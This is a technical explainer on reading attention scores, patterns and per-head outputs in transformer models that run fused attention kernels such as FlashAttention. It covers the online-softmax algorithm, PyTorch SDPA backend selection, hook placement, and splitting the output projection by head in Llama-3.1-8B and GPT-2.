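# Reading attention patterns and per-head outputs when a model runs fused attention kernels

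## What each attention head computes and what a hook can see

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a vector for each token, and updates those vectors layer by layer. Most of a layer's arithmetic processes each token position separately, and only attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer runs many copies of attention in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned weights.

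Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally, often want to know which tokens an attention head drew on and what it passed along. The textbook implementation of attention leaves the data needed to answer both questions in GPU memory. Most models now use a fused kernel such as FlashAttention, a single GPU program that does all the steps and keeps the intermediate results on the chip. The model's output is the same up to rounding, but the kernel never writes the record of which token attended to which to memory that a researcher's code can read. Researchers who want that record have to recover it another way.

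### One head, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer and expressed attention as softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. The formula combines several steps that matter here.

The running example is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta that fits on one GPU. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 32 layers, a width (d_model) of 4,096, 32 attention heads and 8 key-value heads. *AQUA* (2025), a paper on more efficient inference that uses the model as its main testbed, gives the size of each head (d_head) as 128.

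Everything starts from the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In Llama-3.1-8B it is 4,096 numbers long. Write x_i for this vector at position i, after the rescaling that Llama applies before attention. One head then computes:

```
q_i  = rotate_i(x_i W_Q)      k_j = rotate_j(x_j W_K)      v_j = x_j W_V
S_ij = (q_i · k_j) / sqrt(128) + M_ij
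P_ij = exp(S_ij) / (sum of exp(S_ij') over all positions j')
z_i  = sum over j of P_ij v_j
r_i  = z_i W_O
```

The matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V each turn 4,096 numbers into 128, producing the query, key and value respectively. The query at position i and the key at position j determine how much i attends to j, and the value at j is the content that moves to i. Llama also rotates queries and keys, but not values, by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that the dot product of a query and a key reflects how far apart the two tokens are.

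S holds the attention scores, which are the scaled dot products plus the mask M. The mask is 0 where position i may attend to position j and minus infinity where it may not. In a model that predicts the next token, position i may not attend to any later position. Dividing by √128 (about 11.3) keeps the scores from getting too large. If the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d_head. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish.

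P is the attention pattern, the softmax of the scores. Suppose a query can attend to three positions, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same weights, so the scores cannot be recovered from a saved pattern.

The head output z is the average of the value vectors, weighted by the attention pattern. The pattern is hard to infer from z because many different patterns would produce the same z. A query at position 1,000 has a thousand weights, while z has only 128 numbers.

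Finally, W_O turns the 128 numbers of z back into 4,096, giving the per-head result r. Vaswani and colleagues instead concatenate all the head outputs and multiply once by one large output projection. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that this equals multiplying each head's output by its own slice of the matrix and summing the results. Each head can therefore be treated as making a separate addition to the residual stream, which lets us ask what one head contributed. The paper also notes that a head's computation has two separable parts. The attention pattern determines which tokens information comes from, while W_V and W_O determine what information is moved and how it is written to the residual stream.

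### Shared keys and values

In the 2017 design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 sets of queries but only 8 sets of keys and values, which is called grouped-query attention (GQA). *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp et al., 2023) proposed this because a model generating text has to load all the earlier keys and values from memory for every new token, and having fewer key-value heads reduces the amount to load. On the 2020-era model T5-XXL, a version with 8 groups cut inference time from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds per sample, while the average benchmark score fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

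With GQA, reading heads mostly requires care with indices. Four query heads share each key-value head, so query head 13 uses key-value head 3 (13 divided by 4, rounded down), along with heads 12, 14 and 15. The model still has 32 distinct patterns per layer because each head has its own queries, but an edit to one key or value head affects all four query heads that share it. *Weight Patching* (2026) intervenes on the weights of individual heads. Slicing by head was more direct in Llama-2-13B, where no heads share keys or values, than in Llama-3.1-8B, where the implementation had to account for the shared heads.

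### Why researchers want these tensors

Two pieces of work from Anthropic show what the scores, patterns and head outputs are good for.

The company's earlier "attribution graphs" traced how features influence one another as a model processes a prompt. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to stand for something recognizable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a graph could show that Claude 3.5 Haiku's prediction of "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally" token. But the graphs treated attention patterns as constants, so they didn't explain why the model attended to that token and not another, which for many prompts was the main thing to explain.

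Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled the gap by working on the scores. Before the softmax, a score is linear in the residual stream at the query position and linear in the residual stream at the key position. So if each residual vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each side:

```
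S_ij = sum over features a at i, b at j of  (f_a W_Q)(f_b W_K)ᵀ / sqrt(d_head)
```

The formula leaves out rotation and counts the bias and the unexplained remainder as extra features. For the "Sally" prompt, the heads that mattered attended both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" feature from the key side of those heads, the model produced generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

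The method needs the pre-softmax scores because they can be written as a sum, which the softmax does not preserve. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not fully explain the pattern, since positions compete for weight and a high score at one position matters less if another position scores higher still. Analyzing a head will therefore probably require both the scores and the pattern, and may require modifying them as well. Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of heads to get their effects, and fewer than half as many when they froze the patterns of all the other heads. They guess that later heads otherwise compensate.

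*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for browsing what a head does across a large body of text. The tool uses attention patterns, head outputs and the feature-pair method above. The team found that one early-layer head, which earlier work had studied because it tracks the width of a line of text, also does at least two unrelated jobs. It attends between the pieces of long words, and between the two tokens of a year, from "776" back to "1" in 1776. When the team varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a cutoff that neither the example patterns nor the feature pairs had revealed.

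Another head shows that a pattern can be misleading on its own. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to an unrelated word "a", with a weight of 0.87. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" dropped the weight to 0.08. The later head's keys were picking up Zambia-related features that an earlier head had written into the residual stream at that position, rather than anything about the token "a" itself. Luger and colleagues could see this only by examining the scores behind the pattern, and then the earlier head's output.

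Anthropic released the HeadVis interface, but a user who wants to use it with another model has to supply the code that extracts the attention patterns. Extracting them is difficult if that model runs a fused kernel.

### What a hook can reach

Most of these models run in PyTorch, which builds a network out of modules. A module is an object with a `forward` method that takes in tensors and returns tensors. A module can contain smaller modules, as an attention layer does.

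A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a module and PyTorch calls when the module runs. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a forward hook runs after `forward` has computed an output, and receives the module, its input and its output. If the hook returns a new output, it replaces the old one. Changing the input at this stage doesn't affect the output, which has already been computed, but a pre-hook runs before `forward` and can change the input it uses. By default, a forward hook receives only positional arguments. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, Llama's layers pass the residual vectors to the attention module by keyword, so a plain hook there receives an empty input. Registering the hook on that module with `with_kwargs=True` gives it the keyword arguments too.

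A hook on a module gets only the module's inputs and outputs. The only modules inside Llama's attention module are four linear layers: `q_proj`, `k_proj`, `v_proj` and `o_proj` (the output projection). The steps between the first three and the last (the rotation, scores, mask, softmax and weighted sum) are ordinary function calls on local variables, not modules. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, the model currently passes the query, key, value and mask to an attention function, which returns the output and, optionally, the weights. The user can swap this function by changing a setting. The default is SDPA, PyTorch's own attention function, which picks among several fused kernels and an unfused fallback.

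Hooks also missed the attention pattern in older code that didn't use a fused kernel. In a copy of an earlier Llama implementation hosted on Hugging Face, the program adds the mask to a variable called `attn_weights`, applies the softmax, multiplies the result by the values and calls `o_proj`. The full pattern is briefly in GPU memory, but no hook fires on it, and the module discards it at the end unless the caller requests it with `output_attentions`.

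A hook can fail to capture a tensor for two reasons. The tensor may exist in memory but never cross a module boundary, like the rotated queries and keys in Llama or the attention pattern in that older code. Or it may never exist in memory as a whole, like the attention pattern under a fused kernel.

TransformerLens, an interpretability library, lets hooks reach tensors that exist but don't cross a module boundary. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* explains that the library places small named modules inside the model, which return their input unchanged and create a boundary where a hook can fire. For example, a researcher can switch off head 3 of a layer by attaching a function to `hook_z` that sets that head's slice to zero. The added modules don't help with a tensor that the kernel never wrote out, because there is nothing to pass through them.

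### Three groups of tensors

The table groups the tensors of one Llama-3.1-8B layer by whether a researcher can access them while a fused kernel is running. The shapes are for a single prompt of 1,000 tokens.

| Tensor | Axes | Shape | Under a fused kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query projection | batch, position, head, d_head | [1, 1000, 32, 128] | Readable: output of `q_proj` |
| Key and value projections | batch, position, key-value head, d_head | [1, 1000, 8, 128] each | Readable: outputs of `k_proj` and `v_proj` |
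| Attention scores | batch, head, query, key | [1, 32, 1000, 1000] | Never stored |
| Attention pattern | batch, head, query, key | [1, 32, 1000, 1000] | Never stored |
| Head output (z) | batch, position, head, d_head | [1, 1000, 32, 128] | Readable: input to `o_proj` |
| Per-head result | batch, position, head, d_model | [1, 1000, 32, 4096] | Computable from z and `o_proj`'s weights |
| Attention layer output | batch, position, d_model | [1, 1000, 4096] | Readable: output of `o_proj` |

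The linear layers keep the heads side by side, so `q_proj` outputs a tensor of shape [1, 1000, 4096], which the researcher reshapes to separate the heads. This output also comes before the rotation, so multiplying the raw outputs of `q_proj` and `k_proj` gives numbers that look like attention scores but are wrong.

The model never computes the per-head results separately, with or without fused kernels, because it multiplies all the heads by W_O at once. But they can be computed exactly from tensors that a hook can read. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B sets `attention_bias` to false, so there is no bias term and the 32 results sum to the layer's output.

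A tensor's shape is a more reliable guide to its contents than the name a library gives it. In TransformerLens' newer interface, the old name `hook_result` points to a tensor of shape (batch, pos, d_model), according to *TransformerBridge Model Structure*. This tensor has no head axis, so it cannot be the per-head result, which is what `hook_result` meant in the older interface.

The scores and the pattern are hard to read with a hook because fused kernels avoid storing them. They aren't stored because their size grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 1,000-token prompt, each has 32 million entries per layer, or about a billion across the model.

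## How a fused kernel computes attention without storing the pattern

A GPU has a large, slow main memory and a small, fast memory on the chip. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) puts the main memory of NVIDIA's A100 at 40 to 80 GB, with a bandwidth of 1.5 to 2.0 TB per second. Each of the chip's 108 processing units also has 192 KB of on-chip memory, which has a total bandwidth of roughly 19 TB per second across the units. PyTorch keeps its GPU tensors in main memory, so a hook can read only what is stored there. A kernel loads its inputs from main memory, works on them on the chip and writes its results back. Anything it doesn't write back is lost when it finishes.

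### Why plain attention is slow

Plain attention runs as a series of kernels. The first computes the attention scores and writes them to main memory. The second reads the scores, applies the softmax and writes out the attention pattern. The third reads the pattern and multiplies it by the values. Writing the scores and the pattern out in full to main memory is called materializing them.

For a prompt of T tokens, each head therefore moves a T-by-T matrix between the chip and main memory four times. For 1,000 tokens, that is 4 million numbers, while the head's queries, keys, values and outputs total only 512,000 in Llama-3.1-8B (4 × 1,000 × 128). The ratio is T divided by d_head, which is about 8 here and 128 for a prompt of 16,384 tokens. Liu, Bai and Bouganis (2025), in *GatedFWA*, note that scaling, masking and dropout can each add another pass over the matrix.

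Softmax does very little arithmetic for all this memory traffic. D'Alberto and Sirasao (2026), in *The Art of Closed-Formula Defaults*, estimate 0.2 operations per byte moved. In the time an A100 takes to move one byte, it can do about 10 operations outside matrix multiplication, based on the peak rate of 19.5 trillion such operations per second that Dao (2023) gives in *FlashAttention-2*. The GPU therefore spends most of a separate softmax step waiting for memory.

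Dao and colleagues measured how much time avoiding this memory traffic saves. They timed the forward and backward passes of attention together at the size used in GPT-2 medium, with 1,024 tokens and a batch size of 64. Standard attention moved 40.3 GB and took 41.7 milliseconds. FlashAttention moved 4.4 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds, even though it did 13% more arithmetic.

The speedup can be much smaller than the reduction in memory traffic. D'Alberto and Sirasao report 129 times less traffic for their fused kernel on an AMD GPU at 16,384 tokens, but it ran only 1.5 times as fast as the unfused version. The 129 was probably calculated rather than measured, since it exactly equals T/d_head + 1, the result of assuming that every input is read from main memory once. In the analysis by Dao and colleagues, the kernel has to reload some inputs for every block, so traffic still grows with the square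 of the prompt length, though much more slowly than in plain attention.

### Softmax in blocks

The softmax makes attention hard to fit into one kernel because every weight in a row depends on the sum over the whole row, and a group of GPU threads has only a piece of the row at any moment. Bikshandi and Shah (2023), in *A Case Study in CUDA Kernel Fusion*, contrast this with operations that treat each number separately, which are easy to fuse with a matrix multiplication. As far as they know, nobody had published a fused attention kernel before FlashAttention in 2022.

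FlashAttention relies on an older technique, online softmax, which goes through a row in blocks and corrects the earlier results whenever a later block changes them. The kernel cuts the queries, keys and values into blocks. A group of threads takes one block of queries from one head and works through the keys and values a block at a time. For each query it keeps a running maximum m, a running sum l and a partial output o:

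```
m = -infinity;  l = 0;  o = 0
for each block of keys and values:
    s     = (q · keys) / sqrt(d_head) + mask
    m_new = max(m, largest entry of s)
    p     = exp(s - m_new)
    l     = exp(m - m_new) * l + sum(p)
    o     = exp(m - m_new) * o + p · values
    m     = m_new
z   = o / l
LSE = m + log(l)
```

The kernel subtracts the maximum score to prevent overflow. The exponential of 89 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, and subtracting the same amount from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged. But the kernel can't compute the row's maximum until it reaches the last block, so it uses the largest score so far. When a later block contains a larger score, the old exponentials are all too big by the same factor. The kernel corrects l and o by multiplying them by exp(m − m_new), without going back to the earlier keys.

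In a model that predicts the next token, the kernel skips every block whose keys all come after its queries. With blocks of 128 queries and 128 keys, a 1,000-token prompt gives 64 blocks per head, and the kernel skips 28 of them. It never computes the scores in those 28, even on the chip. For long sequences this avoids close to half the work, and Dao reports a speedup of 1.7 to 1.8 times from it.

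### One query by hand

In this example, one query has four keys, with scores 1, 2, 3 and 0 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40. Each value here is a single number, whereas value vectors in Llama-3.1-8B have 128 entries, and the kernel treats each entry the same way. The first two keys form block one and the last two form block two.

In block one, the maximum is 2. The exponentials are exp(1 − 2) = 0.368 and exp(2 − 2) = 1, so the sum is 1.368. The partial output is 0.368 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 23.68.

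In block two the maximum rises to 3, so the kernel multiplies its running totals by exp(2 − 3) = 0.368. The new exponentials are exp(3 − 3) = 1 and exp(0 − 3) = 0.050. The table gives the state after each block, calculated from unrounded numbers.

| | After block one | After block two |
|---|---|---|
| Exponentials for this block | 0.368, 1 | 1, 0.050 |
| Running maximum m | 2 | 3 |
| Running sum l | 1.368 | 0.368 × 1.368 + 1 + 0.050 = 1.553 |
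| Partial output o | 23.68 | 0.368 × 23.68 + 30 + 0.050 × 40 = 40.70 |

The kernel then divides once, giving 40.70 / 1.553 = 26.21. The log-sum-exp (LSE) is 3 + log(1.553) = 3.440, which equals the logarithm of exp(1) + exp(2) + exp(3) + exp(0).

An ordinary softmax gives these four keys weights of 0.087, 0.237, 0.644 and 0.032, and the weighted average of the values is again 26.21. But the kernel never held those four weights. It held 0.368 and 1 during block one, and 1 and 0.050 during block two. The two 1s belong to keys whose real weights are 0.237 and 0.644, because each block used a different maximum and the kernel divided only the output by l. Even someone who could stop the program halfway and look at the chip would find only fragments of the pattern, on different scales.

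Dao's paper and *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024) both misprint the factor that corrects o, adding a stray inverse. Code that copies the misprint would make the old output larger instead of smaller. Bikshandi and Shah's separate paper prints the factor correctly. With the inverse, the example gives 62.05, which can't be an average of numbers between 10 and 40.

### What the kernel returns, and the backward pass

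The kernel writes only the head output z and one LSE for each query and head to main memory. At 1,000 tokens, a Llama-3.1-8B layer has 32,000 LSE values, compared with 32 million entries in the pattern. A score and its query's LSE are enough to compute the corresponding attention weight. A later section uses this to read selected parts of the pattern.

The LSE is there for the backward pass, which computes gradients. Write dz for the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and likewise for the other tensors. The gradients of the values and the scores are then

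```
dV_j  = sum over i of  P_ij dz_i
dP_ij = dz_i · v_j
dS_ij = P_ij (dP_ij - D_i),   where D_i = dz_i · z_i
```

Both dV and dS need the pattern P. Plain attention saves P during the forward pass and reads it back, while FlashAttention recomputes it. The backward kernel loads a block of queries and keys, multiplies them to get the scores, and computes P_ij = exp(S_ij − LSE_i). Because it already has the LSE, it can skip the running maximum and the rescaling. The term D_i is the sum of P_ij dP_ij over all keys, which equals the dot product of the output for query i with its gradient. The kernel can therefore compute D_i from these two short vectors, without the whole row of P.

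Recomputing the attention matrix saves time because the GPU can redo the multiplication on the chip faster than it can fetch a stored matrix from main memory. According to Dao, not storing the matrix also cuts memory use by a factor of 10 to 20, depending on prompt length.

Asking for gradients doesn't expose the pattern, because the kernel rebuilds P in pieces and discards each one after using it. It also computes dP, the gradient with respect to the pattern, in pieces that it discards.

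### What changed up to FlashAttention-4

The loop above is the FlashAttention-2 version. The original 2022 kernel normalized the partial output after every block and saved m and l separately. Dao's FlashAttention-2 divides only once, at the end, and saves m and l combined as the LSE. It also spreads the work for a single head across more of the GPU, and is about twice as fast as the original.

FlashAttention-3 is a rewrite for NVIDIA's H100, where exponentials had become a bottleneck. The H100 can do 989 trillion matrix operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic but only 3.9 trillion exponentials. Shah and colleagues therefore had one group of threads compute its softmax while another multiplied matrices. The kernel still writes out only z and the LSE. It also has an optional mode that rounds its inputs to 8 bits. If a researcher recomputes the weights from the unrounded queries and keys,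 they won't quite match the ones the kernel used in that mode.

In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) adapted the algorithm to the newer B200, which doubled the speed of matrix multiplication but not of exponentials. Their kernel keeps blocks of scores and of the unnormalized pattern in what NVIDIA calls tensor memory. The name could mislead a PyTorch user, because it refers to another on-chip store, with 256 KB per processing unit, and not to PyTorch tensors. The pattern blocks share space there with the score blocks, so the kernel soon reuses it.

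The new kernel also computes some exponentials with a polynomial, on the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (2026) puts the share at 10–25% of each row. The polynomial affects rounding, which the section on numerical drift covers.

A third change affects m and l. As *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) explains, FlashAttention-4 keeps using an old maximum until the new one exceeds it by more than a threshold, which avoids most of the rescaling. The threshold is 8.0, according to *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs*. In the worked example, the maximum rises only from 2 to 3, so the kernel would keep m = 2. The exponentials in block two would then be 2.718 and 0.135, the final sum 4.221 and the partial output 110.64. The division still gives 26.21, and the LSE is still 2 + log(4.221) = 3.440. So the choice of kernel affects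 m and l but changes z and the LSE only by rounding.

Not every new kernel saves the LSE. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that subtracts a fixed number from the scores instead of a running maximum, at least when there is no causal mask, and saves the inverse of the sum for the backward pass. If the fixed number were 0, the saved value in the worked example would be 1/31.19 = 0.032 instead of 3.440. The kernel is 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average across one standard set of benchmark cases. Similar designs may well spread, so a researcher who gets a saved statistic from a kernel needs to know which statistic it is.

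None of these versions stores the pattern, and they all compute the same function, but some of the latest work computes a different one. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* mentions two projects that replace the exponential with a simpler formula to save time. A model that runs on such a kernel uses a pattern that differs from the softmax of its scores, so recomputing the softmax only approximates that pattern. Checking that the weights sum to 1 wouldn't reveal the difference, because the weights in both versions do so as long as the kernel uses the same approximate values for the weights and for their sum. *Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* reports that two related projects require this consistency.

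### How SDPA picks a kernel

Most users never call FlashAttention directly. They load a model whose attention layers call SDPA, and SDPA picks one of four backends.

| Backend name in PyTorch | What runs |
|---|---|
| `FLASH_ATTENTION` | FlashAttention: version 2, unless the user switches on version 3 or 4 |
| `EFFICIENT_ATTENTION` | Memory-Efficient Attention, a different fused kernel |
| `CUDNN_ATTENTION` | The fused attention in cuDNN, NVIDIA's library |
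| `MATH` | Separate steps, unfused |

According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, all backends are on by default, and the function tries to select the best one for its inputs. Each fused kernel accepts only certain inputs. FlashAttention is not the fastest for every input, so PyTorch's *implement ordering*, a code change from before version 2.0, added a simple rule for ordering the kernels.

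The order also depends on the hardware and the PyTorch version. drisspg (2025), a PyTorch developer, reports that release 2.9 made cuDNN the first choice on the H100 and B200. So the same script can run FlashAttention on one machine and cuDNN on another, and upgrading PyTorch can change which kernel it runs. According to PyTorch, the output may differ between backends, and cuDNN may pick a nondeterministic algorithm unless the user sets `torch.backends.cudnn.deterministic = True`.

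Newer FlashAttention versions, by contrast, run only if a user requests them. PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.activate_flash_attention_impl* describes the call, for example `activate_flash_attention_impl("FA4")`, and PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention* (2024) lists FlashAttention-2 as the default, which a user can restore. Running on a B200 is therefore no evidence that a model used FlashAttention-4.

A researcher can restrict the choice with a context manager, as in PyTorch's *torch.nn.attention.sdpa_kernel*:

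```
from torch.nn.attention import SDPBackend, sdpa_kernel

with sdpa_kernel(SDPBackend.FLASH_ATTENTION):
    output = model(tokens)
```

When the block ends, PyTorch restores the previous settings. If the requested kernel can't handle the inputs, PyTorch issues a warning with the reasons. drisspg advises most users to remove such restrictions once their code works, because he has seen people miss out on faster backends after restricting their code to FlashAttention, but accepts that some users need the restrictions for determinism. Interpretability experiments usually need them too, since a comparison between two runs is easier to trust if both used the same kernel. Specifying the kernel takes one line of code.

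### The math backend

The `MATH` backend looks like the solution to the whole problem, since it does the steps one at a time. PyTorch gives equivalent Python code, which comes down to three steps if we leave out dropout:

```
scores  = scale * (q @ k_transposed) + mask
pattern = softmax(scores)
z       = pattern @ v
```
With 16-bit inputs, the backend keeps these intermediate results in 32-bit precision. For a 1,000-token prompt, the pattern of one Llama-3.1-8B layer then briefly takes up 128 MB of main memory.

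A hook still can't read the attention pattern, because SDPA is a function, not a module, and returns only the attention output. Its implementation is compiled C++, so a researcher can't add hook points inside it the way TransformerLens does in a model written in Python.

PyTorch's *Initial private SDP interface and naive composite impl* introduced an early private version of the function that returned both the output and the attention weights, with an option to turn the weights off. Shortly before PyTorch 2.0, the developers removed the option and stopped returning the weights. PyTorch's *[SDPA] Update SDPA API and make function Public* explains that the function's main purpose is to give easy access to fused kernels, which save memory by not materializing the weights. The developers thought it unlikely that a fast fused kernel would ever return them.

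SDPA doesn't return the LSE either. It returns one tensor, while PyTorch's *Function at::_scaled_dot_product_flash_attention* lists nine return values for the internal operator behind the flash backend. Getting the LSE requires calling a function at that lower level or calling a FlashAttention library directly.

Writing out the attention steps in Python makes the pattern available, but `torch.compile`, PyTorch's compiler, can make it unavailable again. The compiler recognizes a matrix multiplication followed by a softmax and another matrix multiplication, and according to drisspg, it replaces all three with a call to SDPA. A researcher who switches to unfused attention and then compiles the model for speed may therefore be running a fused kernel again.

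## Reading each head's output and splitting the output projection

A fused kernel writes the head outputs to main memory, so a researcher can compute what each head added to the residual stream while still using the fast kernel. This takes one hook per layer and one matrix multiplication.

### Why the projection splits by head

The output projection takes in one long vector per position, with the head outputs side by side. In Llama-3.1-8B, entries 0 to 127 come from head 0, entries 128 to 255 from head 1, and so on up to entry 4,095. For H heads of width d, entry c of the result is

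```
(z W_O)_c = sum over k from 0 to H·d - 1 of  z_k (W_O)_kc
```

Each z_k belongs to exactly one head, so we can group the terms by head:

```
concat(z_0, ..., z_{H-1}) W_O = z_0 W_O^0 + z_1 W_O^1 + ... + z_{H-1} W_O^{H-1}
```

Here W_O^h means rows h·d to (h+1)·d − 1 of W_O. Elhage and colleagues pointed out this equality, which is exact apart from rounding because only the order of addition changes.

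Here is the identity for two heads of width two and a residual stream of width four:

```
z_0 = (1, 2)      z_1 = (3, 1)

         1  0  2  0      head 0
W_O  =   0  1  0  1      head 0
         1  1  0  0      head 1
         0  0  1  2      head 1
```

Head 0 contributes 1 × (1, 0, 2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 2, 2). Head 1 contributes 3 × (1, 1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 0, 1, 2) = (3, 3, 1, 2). The two contributions add up to (4, 5, 3, 4), and multiplying the joined vector (1, 2, 3, 1) by the whole matrix gives the same vector.

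### The procedure

This code computes the per-head results for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B in Hugging Face's Transformers library:

```
saved = {}
def save(module, args, output):
    saved["z"], saved["out"] = args[0], output

o_proj = model.model.layers[5].self_attn.o_proj
handle = o_proj.register_forward_hook(save)
with torch.no_grad():
    model(tokens)
handle.remove()

H = model.config.num_attention_heads                  # 32
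z = saved["z"].unflatten(-1, (H, -1)).float()         # [batch, position, 32, 128]
W = o_proj.weight.detach().float().T                  # [4096, 4096]
W = W.reshape(H, z.shape[-1], -1)                     # [32, 128, 4096]
r = torch.einsum("bphd,hdm->bphm", z, W)              # [batch, position, 32, 4096]

error = (r.sum(dim=2) - saved["out"].float()).abs().max()
```

The hook doesn't change how the model runs, so the model still uses the fused kernel. The last line checks that the 32 results add up to the layer's real output. If the model has an output bias, the sum must also include `o_proj.bias`. A 16-bit model rounds its output, so the error won't be exactly zero, but it should be tiny compared with the values. The tensor `r` is 32 times as large as the layer's output, so on long prompts it's better to compute one head at a time, for example `z[:, :, 13] @ W[13]`.

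A small error doesn't prove that the entries were split into the right heads, because the identity holds for any way of dividing them into groups. In the example, grouping entries 0 and 2 together, and entries 1 and 3 together, gives contributions of (4, 3, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 1, 4). These also add up to (4, 5, 3, 4), although neither comes from a real head. Wrongly splitting Llama's 4,096 entries into 64 heads of 64 would also pass the check.

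You can test the grouping by changing one head's slice of the `q_proj` output with a hook and checking which entries of the `o_proj` input change in that same layer. In Llama, only that head's 128 entries should change. The test doesn't work unmodified in OLMo 2, which normalizes the queries of all heads together, so changing one head's query rescales the others.

### Weight layouts

PyTorch's `nn.Linear` stores its weight with the output axis first and transposes it when multiplying, so the slice for one head is a block of columns. GPT-2 in the Transformers library instead uses `Conv1D`, which stores the input axis first, so the slice is a block of rows.

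| Where the weight comes from | Stored shape | Slice for head h, as [d_head, d_model] |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's `o_proj` (`nn.Linear`) | [d_model, H·d_head] | `weight[:, h*d:(h+1)*d].T` |
| GPT-2's `c_proj` (`Conv1D`) | [H·d_head, d_model] | `weight[h*d:(h+1)*d, :]` |
| `W_O` in TransformerLens | [H, d_head, d_model] | `W_O[h]` |

GPT-2 also stores the query, key and value weights in one matrix of shape [d_model, 3·d_model]. The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026) splits that matrix into thirds and transposes each one before putting it into an `nn.Linear`.

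Mixing up the layouts usually raises no error, because W_O is square in many models, including Llama-3.1-8B (4,096 by 4,096) and the smallest GPT-2 (768 by 768). A block of rows then has the same shape as a transposed block of columns, so the multiplication runs either way. In the example, taking rows from the transposed matrix gives (1, 2, 3, 0) for head 0 and (6, 1, 0, 5) for head 1. Both look plausible, but the sum check catches the mistake because they add up to (7, 3, 3, 5) instead of (4, 5, 3, 4).

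### Why the bias belongs to no head

GPT-2's output projection adds a bias vector, b_O, so the attention output is the sum of the per-head results plus b_O. The layer adds b_O once at every position regardless of the head outputs, so giving each head an equal share of it would be arbitrary. Calling the whole projection once per head and summing the outputs is worse, because the total then contains the bias H times. The cleanest option is to list b_O as its own term.

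A bias on the values, by contrast, does pass through a head. The weights in each row of the pattern sum to 1, so z contains the full bias at every position. Suppose (1, 0) of z_0 in the example comes from a value bias. Then (1, 0, 2, 0) of head 0's output is the same on every prompt, and only the remaining (0, 2, 0, 2) depends on the tokens.

Some tools move that constant part into the output bias. TransformerBridge, the newer interface in TransformerLens, folds value biases into the output bias by default in its compatibility mode, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*. Folding leaves the layer's output unchanged but changes the per-head results, so two tools can give different contributions for the same head without either having a bug. The mode also centers the weights that write to the residual stream. Passing `no_processing=True` turns off both steps.

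### How TransformerLens does it

TransformerLens has the split built in, but using it usually means running without the fused kernel. The older class, HookedTransformer, reimplements each model and computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum as separate steps. TransformerBridge wraps the Hugging Face model instead, but according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.position_embeddings_attention module*, it also reimplements attention step by step for Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo, so that a hook can fire at each stage. For fused attention, the plain PyTorch hook above is simpler.

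In HookedTransformer, the `use_attn_result` setting controls whether the code computes each head's contribution separately. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) contains the code for both cases. When the setting is off, as it is by default, the code flattens W_O back into one matrix and multiplies once. When it is on, the code multiplies each head's output by its own slice of W_O, passes the result through a hook point called `hook_result`, sums over heads and adds b_O. A function attached to `hook_result` can read one head's contribution or replace it before the sum.

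A comment in the code warns that the switch can use up GPU memory. Part of the reason is that the code forms every product of an entry of z with an entry of W_O before summing over d_head. For 1,000 tokens of a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the temporary tensor of products has 16.8 billion entries, or about 34 GB in 16-bit precision, compared with 131 million entries in the per-head results. The `einsum` call in the procedure above gives the same answer without the temporary tensor.

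Someone who forgot the switch doesn't need to run the model again, because `compute_head_results`, in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py*, builds the per-head results from the saved z, though with the same wasteful multiplication. `stack_head_results` stacks the results from all layers in a single tensor and can add a remainder term so that the pieces sum to the residual stream.

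In TransformerBridge, `bridge.set_use_attn_result(True)` turns on per-head outputs. Calling this method is safer than changing the setting by hand because in some model families, including Llama, each block holds its own copy of the configuration. The method updates every copy, while a manual change to the top-level configuration has no effect on those blocks. Only two of TransformerLens's attention classes support the setting. If a model uses neither, the method raises an error, and if only some layers use them, it warns and lists the layers that the setting will affect.

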